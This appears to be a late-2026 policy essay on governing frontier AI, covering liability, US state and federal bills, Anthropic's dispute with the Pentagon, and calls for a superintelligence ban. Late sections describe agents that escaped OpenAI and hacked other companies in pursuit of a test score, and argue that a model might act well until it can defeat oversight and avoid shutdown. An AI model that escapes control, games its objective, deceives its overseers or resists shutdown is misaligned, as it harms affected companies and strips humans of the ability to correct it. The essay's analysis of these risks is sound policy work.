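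*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) extends this argument to technology in general. At the federal level alone, politicians propose hundreds of statutes a year against particular technological threats. The article contends that the law must not respond to technology this way, however fast it changes. A general duty to pay for harm caused by carelessness applies to next year's models as well as this year's, while a threshold written in computing operations can go out of date in months.

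But the existing laws that officials use may fit AI poorly. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) describe how the Trump administration's Commerce Department cited national security in June and used its powers over exports to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its latest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to restrict its next model. The government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations.

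This episode is probably the best evidence for Trump's view that a strong president is enough of a guardrail. The administration acted quickly, set up no permanent agency and backed down when it was satisfied. But no developer could have read the rule beforehand, and a president who lost interest could drop it. The episode also weakens the claim that companies avoid delays if there is no new legislation.

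### The race with China

In September, Trump wrote on Truth Social, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", in a post that The Tribune's *If they can't do it, step aside* reproduces. He called opposition to AI and data centres a conspiracy that pleased only China. In Ireland on 13 September, he said the United States was leading China and that he wanted to "keep it that way". He said critics were "bringing up things that won't happen".

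If leadership in AI decides which country is stronger, a slowdown harms national security as well as sales. On this view, Amodei might be willing to give up some of Anthropic's lead, but part of it isn't his to give up because national security depends on it. Sacks predicts that China "will race ahead" if American companies pause all development. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* partly agrees, saying that if only the United States paused, a rogue AI might come from a Chinese developer instead, and Chinese models would eventually overtake American ones. A later section examines the evidence on China.

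Rivalry with China is an argument against voluntary slowdowns and lawsuits as well as regulation. An American lab that slows down voluntarily loses as much time as one that obeys an order, so Trump's reasoning is hard to reconcile with Sacks's "go ahead" unless other American labs keep the lead while the worried ones drop back. American courts can also make OpenAI pay far more easily than they can a developer in Hangzhou. Anyone who favours both liability and the race has to believe that liability slows companies only when the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks, which is what negligence law is meant to ensure in principle.

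### How liability is meant to produce care

Huang, whose company sells the chips that labs train their models on, says developers already face "all kinds of liabilities associated with cybersecurity and damage liability laws", according to TimesLIVE. He fears that talk of doomsday will free them from those laws. Sacks suspects something similar, and told the labs to stop pretending they need "a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability".

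An approval process could do this if courts took an agency's certificate as proof that the developer had been careful, but at present they often do not. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* points out that American judges and juries routinely find safety problems in products that expert regulators had approved. Amodei would keep it that way, since he wants new safety rules to add to existing liability law rather than replace it, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

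In a negligence case, the victim must show that the defendant left out a precaution it should have taken, and that this caused the harm. The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose and sank with nobody on board to save it. A precaution is due if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents:

B < (p₀ − p₁) × L

B is the cost of the precaution, p₀ the chance of an accident without it, p₁ the chance with it, and L the loss if the accident happens. Suppose a monitoring system lowers the chance of a $2 billion accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. This reduces the expected loss by $20 million, so a developer that could buy the system for $10 million is negligent if it doesn't. If the system costs $30 million, the developer is not negligent if it goes without.

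A developer that expects courts to apply this test will buy the system at $10 million without an official telling it to. Developers don't have to wait for approval, and each does the calculation for the model it knows best. The threat of liability also protects people who never bought the product, such as the university whose data was stolen. Sacks thinks this threat is already working. He told the labs that they face "massive product-liability exposure" over any truly damaging cyberattack, and that after the attack on Hugging Face it was "simply good business" to give up some power for reliability.

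A few weeks before Zuckerberg's post, Thomas notes, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle such claims by US states, which alleged that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Meta did not admit wrongdoing. Any board would take notice of a settlement that large. But the states obtained it after the children had used the apps, and from a company rich enough to pay.

### A company too small to pay

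Suppose a precaution costs $3 billion and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion loss from 1 per cent to almost zero. It reduces society's expected loss by about $10 billion, so the company ought to take it. But if the company has only $100 billion in assets, a court cannot collect more than that. The precaution then reduces the company's own expected bill by only about 1 per cent of $100 billion, or $1 billion, so a company that considers only its own finances will not take it.

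The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment proof problem, because a defendant who cannot pay is partly shielded from the court's judgment. In this example, the precaution costs $3 billion and reduces the risk by one percentage point, so it is worth the money only to a company with more than $300 billion to lose. Liability therefore gives the richest developers the strongest incentive to take precautions. It also gives the $100 billion company no financial reason to make a disaster smaller. Reducing the loss from $1 trillion to $200 billion would spare the public $800 billion but save the company nothing, because either loss would bankrupt it.

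The negligence rule narrows this gap in some cases, because a company that has taken every precaution the law requires owes nothing for an accident. Suppose the same $3 billion lowers the chance of disaster from 4 per cent to 3 per cent. A company that skips the precaution expects to lose 4 per cent of its $100 billion, or $4 billion, so it would rather spend the $3 billion and owe no damages. This works only if the company trusts the courts to recognise adequate care in a field where engineers disagree about what that is.

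Huang avoids this problem by denying that a disaster on this scale could happen. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, quotes him as saying that "there is a 0% chance" of AI doomsday. But even if humanity is certain to survive, an accident could cost more than the developer can pay. The botnet that Amodei fears, for example, would kill nobody directly, though damage of hundreds of billions of dollars could exceed what many companies own.

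### Insurance, reputation and prison

The most obvious remedy is insurance. If a developer had to insure itself against a $1 trillion loss, the insurer would charge more for a carelessly built model, and the higher premium would make the $3 billion precaution attractive. But a company that can escape most of the bill through bankruptcy has little reason to buy full cover voluntarily, so the law would have to require it. That would be a new rule, though a different kind from a licence. Few insurers, if any, could pay a trillion-dollar claim, so insurance would help most with accidents that cost more than the developer can pay but no more than its insurer can.

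Courts could also make companies pay for disasters they risked but did not cause. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI considers doing this through punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. In the example, the $100 billion company would not have to pay for $9 billion of the $10 billion in expected harm. If skipping the precaution also gave it a one-in-four chance of causing a minor accident first, a $36 billion penalty after that accident would, on average, make up the difference. However, the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the ordinary compensation, which would allow only a very small penalty after an attack that cost as little as the one in July. The commentary concedes that estimating the harm from a disaster that did not occur is a formidable task, but argues that regulators have to make the same estimate, at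 least implicitly.

Sacks argues that reputation matters too, because the market "already punishes models that behave in unpredictable or unauthorized ways". Losing customers can punish a company quickly, without anyone having to prove a case in court. This works best on repeated small failures, because after a big enough disaster the company may have no future sales left to lose. It also requires customers to hear about the failure, and they may not if it happens inside a lab.

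Criminal law can punish people whom bankruptcy protects. An executive who would risk the company's money might not risk ten years in prison. But prosecutors usually have to prove what a person knew or intended, which could be hard if an AI agent broke into a computer that nobody had told it to touch. They would probably have a stronger case against an executive who had ignored written warnings.

Amodei thinks liability is necessary but not enough, so he also wants an authority that can act before anyone is harmed. Damages cannot compensate people who are dead. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, also wants developers to pay for the harm they do. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) objects to people on the "technolibertarian right" who treat liability as an argument against regulation. The two can coexist, as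 they do for carmakers, who must meet safety standards before selling a car and still face lawsuits after crashes.

### What courts would have to decide

Huang advises applying existing law first, which assumes that this law covers AI. *How Should AI Liability Work Part II*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, says that software has mostly escaped the liability rules that apply to other industries, and predicts that this will change. Some opponents of AI regulation doubt that the courts are ready. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who favoured a federal moratorium on state AI rules, thought it premature to rely on existing tort law while norms for AI were still forming. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replied that such a moratorium could leave a "regulatory vacuum". Marcus quotes the investor Mark Cuban asking Sacks whom he would trust to adapt existing law to AI properly.

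Judges could answer much of this, since they created most of modern American tort law without waiting for legislators. One useful ruling would decide whether a developer is negligent when its agents attack a company without being told to. OpenAI could argue that it did not foresee what happened in July, but a developer sued over a similar attack next year would struggle to argue the same. Hugging Face has an obvious grievance, but Nvidia agreed in September to buy it for $12.9 billion, so Huang's company may end up deciding whether to bring the first suit.

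Another ruling would concern developers' liability when criminals misuse their models. If an extortionist uses a model to lock a hospital's records, the hospital can seldom collect from the extortionist, so it may sue the developer instead. According to Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed Part II*, the United States has removed or severely limited the liability of providers of several foundational technologies, including railways, for what others do with their products. If AI developers received the same protection, Zuckerberg's "significant liability" would shrink, which would weaken his case for leaving safety to each lab.

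Courts may also have to decide whether a lab is negligent when every lab omits the same precaution. Judge Learned Hand considered this question in 1932, in a case about tugboats that went to sea without radios to receive storm warnings. He held that a whole industry can be negligent, so following common practice is no defence. If a court applied this rule to AI, it could give all the American developers a reason to adopt a costly precaution at about the same time, without any agreement among them.

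The hardest test of this approach would be a lawsuit brought before anyone is hurt. The Bulgarian report links to news of a suit that seeks to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing AI. American judges do sometimes forbid an activity in advance, but they generally want evidence that a specific injury is imminent. If they accepted warnings from the labs' own researchers as such evidence, they could halt a training run without a new statute. Otherwise, people who fear a catastrophe would have to wait until some of the harm had occurred before they could sue.

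## Those who want elected governments to set the limits

Courts can make a developer pay for an accident, and customers can stop using its products, but neither decides in advance how much danger the public should face. Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO who oversaw its recommendation on the ethics of AI, argues that governments should decide this. Replying to Amodei's first essay, she welcomed a slower pace but objected to companies "deciding how much risk our societies should accept".

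### The argument from legitimacy

Executives lack legitimacy, meaning the right to make a decision on other people's behalf, partly because of their interests. A company collects the profits if its new model succeeds, but dockers and importers bear much of the loss if the model escapes the company's control and disables a port's computers. The company will therefore probably accept more risk than the dockers would.

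Voters can also remove a minister at the next election if they think she has allowed too much risk, but they can't remove executives such as Amodei and Altman, who answer to boards and investors.

This argument applies even if executives are neither greedy nor mistaken. A surgeon usually understands the dangers of an operation far better than her patient does, and may want only his recovery, but she still needs his consent. Similarly, Amodei could be correct about every danger he describes and still have no right to decide how much of it strangers should bear.

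Ramos asks who would choose the embedded evaluators in Amodei's September plan. She thinks a standards body like the one Hassabis proposes would give AI companies too much influence over how it is run and financed. She also suspects that Amodei's plan might serve to head off regulation just as pressure for it was growing. Amodei partly answers this in his November essay, where he calls for binding law. But Ramos would rather have a government call for the slowdown, because the public would have less reason to distrust its motives. She wants the government to use the slowdown to build an independent oversight institution with its own experts.

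Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, made a similar case three years earlier. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, argued that nobody should rely on developers "marking their own homework", and that only nation states have "the power and legitimacy to keep their people safe". He also promised not to rush to regulate. Those positions are consistent because the argument from legitimacy concerns who should set the limits, not how strict they should be, so a president elected on a promise of few limits has as good a claim to decide as one who promised many.

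The argument is also weaker when harm crosses national borders. A botnet that started in California could cut off hospitals in Brazil, where few people can vote in American elections. Ramos wants the US government to protect the world's population, but American officials have little electoral reason to protect people abroad.

Legislators in both American parties think elected bodies should act. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, says Congress "has a responsibility to get this technology right", according to Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump's AI Moratorium* (2026). Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who used to work at Google, says states have stepped in because Congress has not. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety in November.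 Most Americans seem to agree. In an Annenberg survey cited in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), 65 per cent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 53 per cent of Republicans.

### What governments have enacted

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest of these laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

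California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident threatens someone's life. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 also relies on disclosure and incident reports.

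| Law | Whom it covers | Largest fine | Can an official stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, for the strictest duties | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Not in advance, but the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | $1 million per violation | No |
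| New York RAISE Act | Developers above the same computing and revenue thresholds | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |

A bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have gone further, forbidding developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the text closer to California's. The amended version requires developers to disclose what they are doing but doesn't set a level of safety that a model must reach, so a developer can largely comply by writing an undemanding plan and following it.

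Under another Californian bill, SB 813, private organisations would judge whether a model is safe. In the version State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, the attorney general would license these organisations, and developers could volunteer for certification. Certified developers would have a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. If an organisation revoked a certificate, the developer would lose this defence but could still sell the model. This design would weaken the liability that Huang and Sacks rely on.

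The Commission's powers are much stronger than California's or New York's, but they mainly apply to models on the European market. So they may not cover a model that a company trains and uses only in its San Francisco offices.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, now before Congress, would require developers to disclose information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and let independent organisations check their work. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) traces it to a 269-page discussion draft that the two released in June and then split into separate bills.

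The bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Twenty thousand chips, each performing 500 trillion operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that threshold and under 12 days to reach the European one. The bill would therefore impose no obligations on most start-ups or on a hospital that adapts a small model.

It would also let the US Secretary of Commerce issue an "emergency order" to suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Neither California nor New York gives anyone this power.

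How often a secretary could use this power depends on how catastrophic risk is defined. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June draft defined it as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in property damage. The attack on Hugging Face fell far short of that, so a secretary who wanted to halt OpenAI's work in July would have had to show that something much worse was about to happen.

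#### From a ceiling to a floor

The bill also contains a preemption clause. States could no longer create substantial new duties for AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Those are the main subjects of the state laws on frontier developers. States could still enforce their general laws, regulate companies that use AI, protect children and set conditions for their own purchases.

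On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version with floor preemption, under which stricter state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the difficulty of deciding which law is stricter. One state might require an audit every six months by a firm the developer chooses, while the federal law requires one a year by a firm the government chooses. Both sides could claim to have the more protective rule, and a court would have to decide.

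Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. The revised bill would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. If Congress does not pass the bill by early January, it will lapse and Trahan will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to support it. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber. Even with every Democrat in favour, that would require 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House.

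### One national rule or many state rules

Trade groups want Congress to replace the state laws with a single standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a 1 December panel at which Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said that "a harmonized national approach" matters and that preemption is not a goal in itself. If states define an AI product differently, a company has to work out in each of the 50 whether a law applies to it. Small companies can least afford the lawyers, and Schruers expects some services to leave states where compliance is too hard.

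The volume of state legislation helps his case. By the CCIA's count, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. The association's chief economist estimates, using its own assumptions, that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends mostly on how much state laws would otherwise slow adoption.

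The argument about small companies applies poorly to laws on frontier models, because those laws exempt small companies. Schruers's argument is stronger where state laws contradict each other. He gives the example of laws that require a service to verify its users' ages while restricting the personal information it may collect or keep to do so. But the reporting deadlines in California and New York don't conflict, because a developer that reports every incident within 24 hours satisfies both states. Following the stricter rule everywhere is a burden, but a much smaller one than having to obey two incompatible laws.

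Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. Where a state law actually contradicted the federal one, courts could apply the ordinary rule that federal law prevails. That seems a good way to resolve contradictory duties. It would leave stricter state laws in force, so the trade groups would not get the single set of rules they want.

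Fiefia defends the states as "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments Congress can build on. He was one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter in June opposing the three-year freeze on state laws in the Obernolte-Trahan draft, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The signatories predicted that the industry would use the freeze to get state measures struck down in court. Fiefia told the December panel that three years is a very long time in AI.

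He does accept that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, with the states keeping authority over matters such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety online. This division is sensible in principle, because a rogue agent would not be confined to Utah, but it leaves frontier safety to Congress, which has yet to pass a law on it. None of the three panellists confidently expected a comprehensive law within a year.

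### Burnham's call for a global pact

If rogue agents can cross state lines, they can cross national borders too. On 30 November Andy Burnham told a committee of British MPs that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails for it:

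- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

Burnham bases his warning on advice from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute believes, but is not certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

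Burnham says that waiting for the G20 summit in November 2027 would be too slow, according to *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

American support now looks unlikely. Before the United Nations General Assembly in September, the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures, but neither the United States nor China endorsed the call. Trump told the assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence" and again called AI concerns a "hoax", according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). A compact without the United States and China would leave out nearly all the frontier developers.

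Burnham has some power of his own, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and Parliament could regulate what it does there. But so far he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing. None of his four guardrails currently gives anyone the authority to stop a developer.

### Whether regulators know enough

A government that has the right to set limits may still set them badly. The US testing centre CAISSI, which Amodei suggests as a regulator, receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. At $250,000 per employee, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers. Companies that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research can easily hire away the best of them.

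Officials are short of time as well as money. A Trump executive order allows frontier companies to voluntarily give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Ramos doubts that officials could assess a model that quickly without a massive increase in public expertise. Butler also questions whether existing agencies have the knowledge and coordination to oversee AI.

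However, Sunak said in 2023 that even the developers "don't always fully understand what their models could become capable of". An agency that knows less about OpenAI's model than OpenAI does can still require evidence that the model is safe, and reject that evidence if it is weak.

Congress could also fund more expertise. The June draft would have given the testing centre $300 million over three years, ten times its present annual budget, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). It would also have made large developers hire licensed auditors every six months and give them access to records, staff and systems. Auditors cost the government less than its own inspectors would, but they have a reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them. Utah's lawmakers are considering how to prevent this. One solution would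 be for the agency to assign the auditors and bill the developers.

Schruers says lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure, which is a harder problem that money alone won't solve. An auditor can check whether a company followed its plan, but there is no agreed test yet for whether a model would try to escape human control. Until one exists, even a well-staffed regulator would have to rely on judgement for some of its most important decisions.

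### When a government wants fewer limits

Those who trust elected governments to restrain companies also have to consider that some governments do not want to. The Trump administration has opposed several states' limits. In December 2025 an executive order created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Schatz and other Democrats introduced a bill to repeal the order. EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can override state law without Congress.

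The administration also intervened when a fellow Republican proposed limits. Fiefia's bill in Utah would have made the largest developers publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026 the White House told the state's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia later won a primary against a sitting state senator by 69.5 per cent to 30.5.

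In these cases, one government would have set the companies' limits and another would have opposed them. In Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War), the company set the limits and the government wanted them removed.

#### The two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The contracts always forbade using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts what followed.

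On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would either use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions or declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems.

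In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused. He accepted that the Department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that it could choose another supplier. But he thought current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets with no human involved. He did not rule out such weapons permanently. He objected to surveillance because the law had fallen behind. The government may buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to use Claude lawfully would not rule this out.

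Trump and Hegseth answered that such decisions legitimately belong to elected leaders. When Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products on 27 February, he wrote that how the military fights "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF". Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations, and wrote that the president and the American people would decide, "not unelected tech executives". The 2023 open letter used almost the same words in calling for more limits on AI.

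The Department also had a practical worry, since no commander would want to call a software company in the middle of an operation. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. Amodei told the Department before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the court found no evidence that the company had tried to stop it.

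#### What the courts decided

The government used two statutes against Anthropic, and the company sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August, without a trial, that most of the government's actions were unlawful. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and the Fifth by denying it a hearing beforehand. The statute in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, or alter or shut down a model after delivery, and officials had kept negotiating with the company after calling it a threat. Lin also wrote that the Department was free to choose its own AI supplier.

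The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, had refused in April to suspend the ban while it considered the second case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) records that the court was reluctant to manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, under a broader statute that covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority counted training a model to refuse certain tasks as manipulation. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the definition depends "on what Anthropic does,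 not why Anthropic does it".

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it meant deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions officials disliked.

Both rulings on the statutes can stand because the statutes are worded differently, but the courts disagreed about motive. Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Department had acted because of the contract dispute. It noted that officials had kept doing business with Anthropic during its years of public advocacy for AI safety.

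On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*). There was no news of a decision by early December. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the appeals court's ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

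#### Which part of the government should decide

Hegseth is right that nobody elected Amodei, and a military could hardly function if it had to ask its suppliers' permission. But a company does not gain control of the military by declining to sell a product for one purpose. The Department could buy from someone else, as both Amodei and Judge Lin acknowledged. Anthropic's refusal would amount to a veto only if no other supplier could do the work, or if the military depended on Claude too heavily to switch.

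The argument from legitimacy also applies to the Department. A department that wants a surveillance tool benefits from loose limits on surveillance, much as a company benefits from loose limits on its product, while the people whose records it buys lose privacy. Congress is better placed to weigh the department's interests against theirs. It could require a warrant for buying Americans' location records, or specify when a weapon may select its own targets. "All lawful uses" would then exclude whatever Congress had prohibited, and neither Hegseth nor Amodei would make the final decision.

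The dispute also supports the worry that officials would use a power to stop models against developers they dislike. Lin found that officials had done something similar with a procurement law. The FRONTIER Act's requirement of an "imminent catastrophic risk" is much narrower than "otherwise manipulate". But the D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon could act before hearing Anthropic's objections because the matter was urgent. A commerce secretary who declared an emergency would probably ask a court for the same deference.

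## Those who want development stopped and those who think the danger exaggerated

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would halt one dangerous model while every other developer carried on. Some critics want the other developers to stop too, and some doubt that any model will come close to justifying such an order. Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, found responses to Amodei's September essay ranging from dismissal as a marketing ploy to the complaint that "pacing is nowhere near enough". Amodei's case for pacing assumes that AI is dangerous enough to slow down but safe enough to continue. Those who want a halt think it is too dangerous to continue, while the sceptics see too little danger to justify slowing down.

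### A ban with two conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute issued a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence calling for a ban on its development. The institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full text. The ban would last until most scientists agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and control it, and until the public strongly supported building it. It targets systems that would "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", not AI tools, which the organisers hope people will use to solve pressing problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' own polling found 64 per cent in agreement and 5 per cent in favour of the status quo.

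Polls can measure public support, but the Statement doesn't specify which scientists count or how many of them make a consensus. A law would need more detail. Nobody can check whether a model outperforms every human until it is trained, so legislators would have to ban something measurable beforehand, such as training runs above a set amount of computing power. They would then have the same trouble that Amodei and Altman have in choosing a threshold.

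### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, where Nate Soares is his colleague. In their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that any superintelligence built with anything like present methods will kill every human being.

They start from the fact that nobody writes down a model's goals. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, and developers then have to guess from its behaviour what it has come to pursue. "We already have very little ability to understand and control what AIs are after," their colleague Rob Bensinger said after Coxon's resignation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026).

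A model may also pursue something other than what its training rewarded. Natural selection favoured people who liked sweet food because sugar gave them energy, but their descendants invented sweeteners that provide almost none. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence's goals to be similarly loosely connected to its training, and so to leave little room for human welfare. Such a system could come into conflict with people without hating them, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, more computers and nobody able to switch the system off. They think humans would lose any such conflict.

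Engineers normally deal with dangers of this kind by trial and error, but here they can run trials only on models too weak to defeat humanity. If the first model strong enough to do so behaves differently once it can get away with it, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

The argument also applies to careful companies and democratic countries, so the two want a treaty that stops the work everywhere. In the book, they suggest that nobody should own more than eight of 2024's best AI chips without international monitoring. Developers now train frontier models on many thousands of chips.

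A year later, a post named after the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares writing as So8res, and Sabien, 2026), reviewed the summer's incidents. It describes agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet, and by July were hacking other companies, choosing leaders and sacrificing themselves for the group. These events are good evidence that developers can't reliably predict what their models will pursue. They are much weaker evidence that a superintelligence's goals would be fatal to humans, because the agents were pursuing a test score, which is close to what their training rewarded, and did little damage.

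The argument is also hard to test, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect a dangerous model to behave well until it can win. Good behaviour from ever stronger models would therefore not undermine their argument. A theory that let engineers predict a model's goals before training would, because the argument assumes that engineers understand models roughly as well as they do now.

### Amodei's assurance that the risks can be small

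In his November essay, Amodei writes that the risk of losing control of AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks they can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

Mowshowitz agrees that careless developers make AI more dangerous, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he objects that Amodei asserts, without arguing, that the same diligence will work for superintelligence. Anthropic's strategy depends on this assertion, because a company can't justify leading the field to set a good example if even the most careful development is likely to end in disaster. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence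 suggests that Mowshowitz is right to ask for an argument.

Amodei has promised to stop if he comes to believe that safe development is impossible. Mowshowitz says Amodei has not explained how he would find out. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about testing, the decisive evidence would come too late for him to act on, so his promise would protect the public only against models that misbehave while there is still time to stop.

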